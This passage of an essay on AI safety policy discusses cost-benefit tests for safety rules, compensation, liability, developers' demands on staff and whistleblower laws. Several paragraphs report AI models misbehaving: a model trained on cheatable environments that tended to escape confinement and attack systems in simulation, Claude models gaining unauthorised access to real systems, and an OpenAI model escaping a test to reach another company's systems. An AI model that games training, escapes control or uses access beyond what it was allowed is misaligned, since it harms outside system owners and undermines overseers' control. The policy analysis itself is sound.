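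Upshur wanted officials to use more coercive methods only after gentler ones had failed. This works for tuberculosis, because when a patient stops taking his pills, officials can see that persuasion has failed while there is still time to try something else. For AI, officials often have to judge in advance whether a gentler measure would fail, because a catastrophe that can happen only once would leave no chance to try another. They therefore need some estimate of how much each measure reduces the danger.

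### A hundred dollars each

Suppose a rule requires stronger security at every frontier developer, and the resulting price increases cost each of 330 million Americans $100, or $33 billion in total. If the rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all of them by 1 in 100,000, it saves 3,300 lives in expectation, at $10 million each. A reduction of only 1 in a million would save 330 lives in expectation, at $100 million each.

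Economists judge the cost of preventing a death against the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's current official value is $14.2 million, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), since updated to 2025 prices and incomes.

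| | Risk falls by 1 in 100,000 | Risk falls by 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 3,300 | 330 |
| Cost per expected life | $10 million | $100 million |
| Value of the protection to each person | $142 | $14.20 |
| Cost to each person | $100 | $100 |

The rule's benefits exceed its costs in the first case and fall far short of them in the second. It breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 142,000. This calculation may undervalue the protection, because the value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about ordinary dangers, such as car accidents, that kill one person and leave society intact, so it doesn't include the loss of a whole society.

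A rule can pass this test and still impose too large a burden. Suppose a milder rule would cost each person $10 and lower the risk by 8 in a million, while a strict rule would cost $100 and lower it by 10 in a million. The strict rule gives each person $142 worth of protection for $100, and the necessity test doesn't rule it out, because the milder rule is less effective. But the extra $90 lowers the risk by only another 2 in a million, which is worth about $28. Officials should therefore check whether each increase in the burden is proportionate, as well as the total burden.

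Not every agency prices lives this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency had long valued a life at about $11.7 million, according to Lubin's *Trump team accused of lowering the value of a human life*. In January 2026, it stopped putting money values on the health benefits of an air-pollution rule. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the agency thought the old figures implied too much certainty. Critics replied that it now valued a life at zero.

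The agency's worry applies even more to AI, since nobody has measured how much a security rule lowers the chance of extinction. But an analysis that counts the costs in dollars and puts no figure on the benefits will tend to make any safety rule look like a waste of money. A break-even figure avoids both problems, because officials don't have to estimate exactly how much the rule lowers the risk, only judge whether the reduction is at least 1 in 142,000.

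### The same bill for ten thousand people

Now suppose the rule instead closes down a line of research, and the whole $33 billion falls on the 10,000 people who work in it. Each loses $3.3 million in pay and shares. The total cost and the expected number of lives saved haven't changed, so an analyst who only adds up totals will rate the two rules equally, which most people would say is a mistake.

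Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a rule is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it, and they compare people's objections one at a time without adding them up. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) applies this to risk by looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save every child, but each will have a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. About 1,000 children will probably die if we choose the second vaccine, but Frick thinks we may choose it because it gives every child better prospects.

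The $100 rule passes Frick's test. If it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, everybody pays $100 for protection worth $142. The rule that falls on the staff fails, because each of them gives up $3.3 million for the same $142 worth of protection, while nobody else would lose more than $142 without the rule. A staff member's objection to the rule is therefore more than 23,000 times as large as anyone else's objection to having no rule.

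But a complete ban on adding up benefits across people is hard to accept. Suppose that closing the research lowered the risk by 1 in 1,000. That would save 330,000 lives in expectation, but the protection would be worth only $14,200 to each person, still far less than $3.3 million. A strict contractualist would have to side with the staff. Frick, however, accepts that contractualist reasons can give way to other moral considerations, including the number of people affected. When they do, the justification is again a lesser-evil one, and the staff have lost something they had a right to.

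Compensation can often avoid the conflict. The government could collect $100 from each of 330 million people and give $3.3 million to each of the staff, which would leave everyone in the same position as under the original rule. This works because the loss is money, whereas one engineer's loss of privacy cannot be spread over the whole population.

### How much is it worth spending on AI risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this kind of reasoning to the whole danger from advanced AI. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000), so spending around 5% of GDP every year for two decades could be reasonable. The argument gives no weight to future generations. Jones compares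 this spending with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

How much is worth spending also depends on how much the spending lowers the risk. In the baseline, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now, that precautions can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, and zero in nearly all the rest, where the risk was very low or spending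 hardly reduced it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones summed up his advice as spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion, a year.

The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP looks far too high on Jones's own assumptions. Over ten years, it comes to about $134,000 per person, but cutting the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely reason is that the model treats ten years' income as one unit but values a life in single years of consumption, which would overstate the benefit tenfold. If the units matched, even the first dollar of spending in the baseline would buy only about 40 cents' worth of protection, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The simulations seem to have the same problem.

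This doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. Removing a 1% risk of death would still be worth about $100,000 to each person, but we lack evidence about how much risk a given sum removes. Spending $310 billion would cost each American about $940. At the official value of a life, that would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by about 1 in 15,000. The first precautions might easily achieve that if companies have neglected simple, effective ones, a possibility Jones's model doesn't allow for.

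As Jones notes, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley likewise argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending on preventing catastrophes in general without giving any weight to future generations. They advise governments against relying on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, because it could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Their approach limits the total burden to what people would pay for their own protection, which makes compulsion easier to defend because officials can justify the burden to those who bear it.

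The willingness to pay also depends on how much people value becoming richer. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for rapid growth. In his model, a 1 in 3 chance of extinction can be worth it if every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. If extra consumption soon stops adding much, only a much smaller risk is worth taking. The value of extra consumption also affects how much people lose when a safety rule delays useful AI, and any full account of the rule should include that loss.

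### When experts disagree by a factor of a thousand

If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of spending in Jones's model is zero, even with its generous figures. Experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than that factor of ten. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts, in which the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing an extinction-level event and a tenth of respondents gave it 25% or more. Experts would probably disagree even more about how much a particular rule reduces the danger, because people who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether better security would help.

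Averaging the estimates doesn't solve the problem. Suppose half of the experts think the $100 rule lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and the other half think the reduction is 1 in 10 million. The average is about 1 in 20,000, so the rule passes comfortably despite the sceptics' estimates. Even if only one expert in ten believed the high figure and the rest thought the rule useless, the average would be 1 in 100,000 and the rule would still pass. Using the median instead would ignore the one expert in ten, who might be right.

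Officials have to look at the reasons behind estimates of catastrophic risk. A high estimate deserves weight if its author can describe how the catastrophe would happen, point to AI systems that have done some of the steps, and explain how the rule would interrupt them.

Expert surveys can also mislead by grouping harms of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. But the survey counted either a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. If a life is valued at $14.2 million, a million deaths are 142 times as bad as losing $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn that their thresholds might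 not be equivalent and that the figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies. Such a survey is therefore a poor basis for setting the size of a fine, though it is a good reason to investigate a risk.

Disagreement matters less when a measure is cheap. A rule that costs each person $1 is worth having if it lowers the risk by 1 in 14 million, and many sceptics could accept that. For heavier burdens, it helps if officials can undo them. If a two-month pause turns out to be pointless, people lose two months, and a government can compensate them for the time. A ban that ends thousands of careers is much harder to reverse, so it needs better evidence. Waiting for the experts to agree also carries a risk, because human extinction can't be reversed.

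### Payment for stopping

Robert Nozick denied that the state may force people to help others, but he thought that people sometimes owe compensation to someone they stop from endangering them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considers a man with epilepsy who might have a seizure at the wheel. Others may forbid him to drive, even though he might never have hurt anyone. But driving is an ordinary activity that matters a great deal in most people's lives, so the ban puts him at a disadvantage. Those who become safer must compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers for fun, because that is not an ordinary activity.

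Anthropic's foreign engineers were in much the same position as the driver. The order took away a tool that their colleagues could lawfully have kept, on the grounds that someone among the many people it covered might misuse the tool. The researcher with the safeguard-stripping method has a weaker claim to compensation, because her work is so unusual. On Nozick's view, she might get help moving to another topic, but not the value of her lost promotion.

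American constitutional law has a similar principle. In Armstrong v. United States (1960), a company building boats for the navy defaulted, and the government took the unfinished hulls. Suppliers whom the company still owed money lost their claims on the boats. The Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate them, because the Constitution bars it from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the public as a whole should bear. The natural objection to taking $33 billion from 10,000 people is that it, too, would make a few people bear a public burden alone.

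The obvious objection to extending this principle to every model that a government makes developers withdraw, as they would like, is that nobody is owed payment for ceasing to endanger others. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the same court upheld a Virginia law that forced people to cut down their ornamental cedars, which carried a fungus that was ruining nearby apple orchards. The state paid for the felling but not for the loss of the trees. If governments had to pay companies to stop every dangerous activity, a company could recklessly build a dangerous model in the hope of being paid to withdraw it.

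The reply is right that a company selling a model with a serious fault has no claim to the profits it would have made by exposing people to danger. But this applies only if the danger is real, which Anthropic disputed in June. A government that had to pay for its mistakes would have a good reason to check its evidence before ordering a company to withdraw a model, but it might also hesitate when it should act. It would therefore be sensible to pay only when the evidence was poor at the time, and not when a reasonable fear turned out to be false.

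It also matters which of a person's losses come from stopping the danger. The researcher isn't entitled to carry on, but if a new rule ended her project after three years of careful, lawful work, the public could reasonably pay for her to retrain, just as Virginia paid for the felling. Compensation can also encourage people to report dangers. Governments that cull poultry to stop bird flu usually pay farmers for the birds, partly because farmers who expect to lose everything may hide an outbreak. A researcher who discovers that her own method is dangerous might likewise hide it if she expected no compensation.

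People who endanger nobody have the strongest claim to compensation. The shopkeeper should be repaid for his lost takings, and so should a customer who lost a paid service because officials used a crude measure when an equally effective one would have spared her. Some losses can't be fully repaid, just as a pension can't fully make up for a soldier's lost leg. Money may still be owed, but paying it doesn't make an excessive burden acceptable.

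### Developers or taxpayers

Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts who was responsible for dealing with AI risks. The experts named general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, including governments and regulators, and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. Members of the public seem readier to assign themselves some responsibility. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States, many of whom called on users and the public, as well as government and industry, to deal with the risks. Li and colleagues also cite a survey by David and colleagues in which American adults assigned more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations.

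These answers don't show who should pay. Li and colleagues asked about everyday chatbot failures, such as a bad recipe for someone with a nut allergy, where users can protect themselves by checking. Participants were also often unaware of problems that begin with a developer's decisions, such as how it collects data, so they may have underestimated what developers could do. The most capable party also shouldn't always bear the expense. For example, a government may be responsible for inspecting AI companies and still charge them for the inspections.

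The case for making developers pay first is that they create the risk and profit from it. Law professor Gabriel Weil points out in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that the price of an AI product doesn't reflect the risk to people who neither make it nor buy it. If those people can sue for the harm they suffer, the developer has a reason to take precautions, and the government doesn't need to know which precautions work. Weil thinks that nobody can specify those precautions yet and that the companies have most of the expertise.

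How much protection this gives depends on the legal standard. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges regard AI as socially useful.

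AI companies can't defend themselves against a negligence claim merely by showing that their rivals are just as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat lost its cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. The court applied much the same proportionality test as the one for the $100 rule.

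Neither standard works for the worst disasters, which would cost more than a company could pay or, in the case of human extinction, leave nobody to sue. Weil says insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, which at the official value of a life is enough for about 700 deaths. Friedman mentions an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay. Once damages exceed what a company can pay, liability gives it no extra financial reason to prevent a larger disaster.

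Weil would charge companies for disasters that nearly happened. Suppose an AI system causes a harm for which victims can recover damages, and the evidence shows that its release carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of extinction. The expected loss is 100 lives from the first danger and 8,000 from the second. Courts would add punitive damages for this risk to the ordinary damages, spreading them over the cases in which someone can sue. At $14.2 million a life, the total would be about $115 billion, and almost all of it would depend on the chance of extinction, the least certain number in the calculation. Weil replies that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased on average. But nobody could check for bias, because we can't observe how often extinction happens. Current American law also allows punitive damages only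 for malice or recklessness.

Friedman proposes that if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the others would have to cover the rest in proportion to how risky each of them was. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety techniques, which could weaken the incentive to race. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from measures such as computing power and revenue, but on those measures a large, careful company would owe more than a small, reckless one. A company that pays for a rival's mistakes also needs some way to prevent them, such as a right to inspect the rival's safeguards. Even together, the companies couldn't pay for a disaster on the scale of the pandemic.

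The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits American nuclear operators' legal liability for a radiological accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues note that victims could collect quickly, but that the cap doesn't limit the harm itself. Victims or taxpayers would have to bear any losses above the cap.

Taxes can pay for protection before anything goes wrong, and they spread the expense over everyone who benefits. They are therefore the right way to compensate people who endangered nobody and to fund defences that no single company would build. They are a bad way to fund a developer's own precautions, because a company has less reason to choose a safer design if the public pays for its precautions. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI systems and spending the revenue on safety research. This tax would make the industry pay without requiring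 anyone to prove who caused what, but a careful company would pay as much per chip as a careless one.

Companies will try to pass on any cost the law places on them through higher prices or lower pay. If a rule applies to only one developer, its shareholders and staff will probably bear most of the cost, because customers can switch to a cheaper rival. A rule that applies to every frontier developer stops companies from undercutting each other on safety, but it is also more likely to make users pay, because they can't switch to a frontier developer that avoids the cost.

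## What can an AI company require of its own staff?

Safety measures can burden a developer's staff in ways besides lower pay. Their employer can monitor their work, lock them out of systems, forbid them to discuss what they know and cancel their projects. The employer rarely needs a new law to do this, because staff agreed to follow its instructions when they took the job. How much that agreement justifies depends on what they knew when they signed and what they would lose by leaving.

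### What developers already ask

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of a company reassigning its staff. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began an effort to harden the company's defences that took priority over other work, including research. The team thought that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's use of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had outgrown its controls. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their old work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. The post, published on 31 August, is about tests in which Anthropic's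 models got into outsiders' computer systems, but the reassignment began months before the company discovered those incidents.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn by trial and reward. For about a month, it asked the people who had built these environments to test and repair them, and it flagged more than 10% as faulty. To see how much such faults matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its confinement and attack other systems, but none of the company's public models behaved as badly. Anthropic designed and ran this experiment itself, and the model got far more faulty training than a normal model would. Even so, the result is a much better reason for halting people's work than a general appeal to safety.

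Anthropic also cut the number of people with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and expanded its monitoring of company machines and of the AI agents that staff run. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited knowledge of sensitive projects to the people working on them and was scanning fingerprints at the doors of some offices. Security training is a lighter demand. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that 99% of its employees had completed its basic security courses and that security now counted in every employee's performance review.

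Companies have some reason to worry about insiders. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using or attempting to use a device to intercept conversations. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, they allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room he was not authorised to enter, and that security staff later found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. The allegations have not been proven in court, and the authorities have not publicly established that any foreign government was involved.

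Monitoring will also cast suspicion on innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 staff, one of whom is stealing secrets, and its monitoring system wrongly flags 1% of honest people each year. The company will investigate about 30 honest employees to catch one thief. If only 100 people can open the most dangerous files, the company can watch them closely and will wrongly flag about one. Restricting access is therefore often milder than monitoring everybody, since most people lose little when they can't open files they don't need.

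### Agreement, pay and the cost of leaving

The contractual justification for these demands is that staff agreed to them, are well paid and can leave. An engineer who earns several times the national average, partly for keeping secrets, has little reason to object to keeping them. But her high pay also makes it expensive to leave.

Much of the pay comes in shares that typically vest over four years, which means the employee gradually comes to own them. Suppose the engineer received shares worth $1.6 million when she joined, a quarter of which vest each year, and the price has since risen fivefold. Each remaining year of vesting is now worth $2 million. If she leaves after two years for an employer that offers her $600,000 a year in shares, she gives up $2.8 million over the next two. The company isn't taking anything she has already earned, and few people would call her oppressed. But she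 will put up with a lot before she resigns, so her staying is weak evidence that she finds a new rule acceptable.

A colleague on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, may have a bigger problem than money. When her job ends, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

How far a company can restrict its staff's later work depends on where they work. California refuses to enforce almost all agreements not to work for a competitor, so it is easier to leave a developer for a rival in San Francisco than in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to such agreements for up to a year, with pay. A researcher who spends a year away from such a fast-moving field may still find that much of her knowledge is out of date.

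Consent covers only what the contract made clear, so a company that reveals a term only when an employee leaves can't claim that she accepted it when she joined. Terms that change later are harder to judge. American employers can usually change the terms of ordinary employment for the future, and courts often treat staying in the job as acceptance, but staying is poor evidence of consent when an engineer has $2.8 million at stake. But no developer can foresee every precaution, and security rules written for the models of 2024 would not have been enough for those of 2026. A sensible compromise would let a company change how people do their jobs but require fresh agreement for intrusions into the rest of their lives. If a new burden is heavy, the company could also let people who object leave with some of their unvested shares. Anthropic's reassignment seems easy to defend on this basis because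 it was temporary, the engineers were still doing engineering, and each team knew what it had to do to get its old work back.

### The employer as a government

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Private Government* (2017) that the employment contract settles much less than people think. On her account, a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. Employers do this, and she calls their government private because workers have little say over the rules and no standing to demand reasons for them. One of her examples is Apple, which made its shop workers queue unpaid for up to half an hour a day to have their bags searched. She rejects the reply that workers can always quit, because Italians could emigrate under Mussolini and he was still a dictator.

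In a response printed in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for workers penalizes companies that treat them badly. This is fairly convincing for star researchers, whom rival developers try to hire with enormous offers, but less so for an engineer on a visa or a contractor paid hourly to check a model's most disturbing outputs.

Anderson accepts that companies need managers who give orders. She discusses four ways to protect people from those who govern them: the freedom to leave, the rule of law, rights that no order may override, and a voice in making the rules. A developer could apply these to its staff by publishing its monitoring rules before using them, staying out of their private lives, consulting them about new restrictions, and letting anyone under suspicion respond to the evidence. It could do all this and still guard its model weights closely. Consultation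 might also improve security, because the people who use a system every day know which rules their colleagues ignore.

### Protecting the public or protecting the company

Like any business, an AI company may ask its staff to keep a launch date secret, and their contract is enough to justify this. But if the contract is doubtful, because a term was hidden or leaving would be ruinous, the company has to appeal to a duty. The purpose of the demand then matters because, as Tadros points out, a duty to bear a cost is a duty to bear it for a particular purpose. Staff who train a dangerous model help to create the danger, so they have a stronger duty than strangers to accept limits that reduce it, but no similar duty to accept limits that protect the share price.

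We can sort these demands by asking whether there would still be a strong reason for a rule if breaking it did the company no harm. If so, the rule protects the public.

| Demand on staff | Danger to the public that it reduces | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Losing access to model weights | Theft by criminals or hostile states | Keeps its most valuable asset |
| Moving to security work | Break-ins and models that escape control | Fewer failures and lawsuits |
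| Stopping work to repair faulty training | Models that learn to cheat | A more reliable product, but later |
| Secrecy about how to defeat safeguards | Misuse by anyone who learns the method | Less embarrassment |
| Secrecy about products and prices | None | A head start on competitors |
| A promise never to criticise the company | None, and it may hide dangers | A better reputation |

Most of these demands serve both purposes. That doesn't make them unjustified, but it makes them easy to extend too far. If a model has a serious jailbreak, publishing the method would help criminals, so staff should keep it secret. Telling a regulator that the jailbreak exists would mainly embarrass the company. A confidentiality rule that forbids both disclosures is too broad, because the risk of helping criminals justifies only the ban on publishing the method.

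### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that one of them, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million at risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days of the Vox report and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their promises, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

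The contractual justification offers these terms little if any support. Many staff learned of them only when they were leaving. They stood to lose pay they had already earned, whereas the engineer with unvested shares loses only future pay. They also could not avoid the demand by quitting, because quitting triggered it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that broad confidentiality terms kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

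Agreements like OpenAI's also make former employees' silence weak evidence that a company is safe. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company without criticising it, and an outsider initially thought it 50% likely that the company was hiding a serious danger. If all ten were free to talk, and each had a 30% chance of speaking up about a real danger, there would be less than a 3% chance that they would all keep quiet about it. The outsider's estimate should then fall to about 3%. If an agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 1%, all ten would keep quiet about a real danger 90% of the time, and the estimate should fall only to about 47%. This assumes that the ten decide independently, which former colleagues may not. Even so, a careful company that silences its staff loses good evidence of its carefulness.

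Secrecy also stops developers from learning from each other's accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might have gone on running tests with the same weakness.

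### Reporting a danger at personal cost

Staff may have duties to the public that aren't in their contracts. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computer scientists, obliges members to report signs of risks that might cause harm. It also states that members may need to blow the whistle if leaders fail to act, but that misguided reports can themselves do harm. A structural engineer who breaks her profession's rules can lose her licence, but AI researchers don't need one, so the association can do little worse than expel them. The legal right to refuse dangerous work mainly concerns danger to the worker herself rather than to the public.

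Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee, "the tester", who foresaw the OpenAI escape, in which a model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tester should obviously tell her manager, which requires little sacrifice. It is harder to say whether she must go to the authorities if her manager ignores her and she expects to lose her job for doing so.

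In the early 1980s, the philosopher Richard De George gave an influential account of when employees should blow the whistle. He argued that an employee may go outside the company if its product threatens serious harm and she has tried her superior and then every other internal route, up to the board. She must do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will work and is worth the risk to her. These conditions keep the duty close to the duty of easy rescue, because they don't require her to take a large personal risk with little chance of success. But they suit defective cars better than AI models. The tester's evidence is a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet, and trying every internal route could take longer than the test she wants to stop.

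Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in 1996 that whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm and often lose far more than a duty of rescue could require. He based the duty on complicity instead, so that an employee must speak up if her own work would otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. This gives the tester a stronger duty than a colleague in sales who overheard her, and it explains why she might have to accept a real loss. However, Davis's duty applies only if the company is doing something seriously wrong. If its managers have considered her warning carefully and disagree, she may have no duty to go further, though she might still be right to.

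On either view, how much we can expect of the tester depends partly on how much she would lose by reporting, and the law can reduce that loss.

### What California's law protects

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not punish a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

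Her report qualifies if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

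- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A report also qualifies if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, for instance by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Such a report doesn't have to meet the catastrophic threshold, although Sayidali and colleagues describe SB 53 as protecting safety disclosures only above it.

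She may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her own managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except any accused in a report. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with recognising that staff need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

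SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This could matter a great deal in cases like one Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. But child-safety concerns would seldom meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the new burden of proof might not have applied to her.

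The narrow definition of a covered employee leaves out most of a developer's staff. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. She can safely report that her employer has violated SB 53, but not that it is doing something very dangerous but legal. The definition also doesn't mention contractors or former employees. The list of permitted recipients for reports omits journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 makes that office responsible for collecting reports of critical incidents. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

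The tester would probably count as a covered employee, since her job is to assess such risks. But a break-in at one company might not cause $1 billion in damage. SB 53 might not protect her warning unless she had grounds to expect something much worse or could point to a broken transparency rule.

### The federal bill

No general federal law protects her either. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and that protections for private-sector workers generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help her much more. It would cover employees and independent contractors, including former ones, at any company engaged in commerce. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone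 steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.

Reports could go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company. Somebody who suffered retaliation could get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first. The bill already covered contractors when Grassley introduced it, though Sayidali and colleagues say a later version extended protection to them.

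The bill has its own weaknesses. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so if an employee took confidential files to prove her point, her employer might dispute that she had acted lawfully. The bill also refers to a failure to respond to a danger, so a company could argue that she reported the danger before it had a chance to respond. She would then have to show that she reasonably believed it was already failing to act.

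Congress has made little progress on the bill. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to a Senate committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that the Democrats control. They might find support there, as the bill's original sponsors came from both parties.

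Another federal bill could affect California's existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that a House package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of one of the package's authors. The June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections, but its authors later split it into separate bills. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the draft's safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which one author has since been reworking to override only less stringent state laws.

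Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would have done much for Kokotajlo, because they protect reports to officials and people inside the company, and he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public. Limiting protection to those channels makes sense for details that an attacker could use, but much less sense for a former employee's opinion that the company is careless. Legislators could forbid companies to take back earned pay over such criticism while still letting them protect trade secrets.

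## Why can soldiers be ordered into danger when employees can refuse?

AI companies mostly ask their staff to give up time, privacy or the freedom to speak. If a company told an engineer to risk her life, American law would sometimes allow her to refuse and keep her job, whereas a soldier who refused a similar order could go to prison. In 2015, the philosopher Ned Dobos asked what could justify this difference. Hardly anyone thinks that a civilian employer may punish its staff for refusing to die, so the military is a rogue employer unless it has some special justification.

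Dobos asked about soldiers who disobey to save themselves. Writers on military obedience more often discuss soldiers who disobey for reasons of conscience. For instance, *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) examines the dilemma of an officer whose lawful orders conflict with professional ethics. US military law gives soldiers some protection when they refuse to commit a war crime, but almost none when they refuse because they don't want to be killed.

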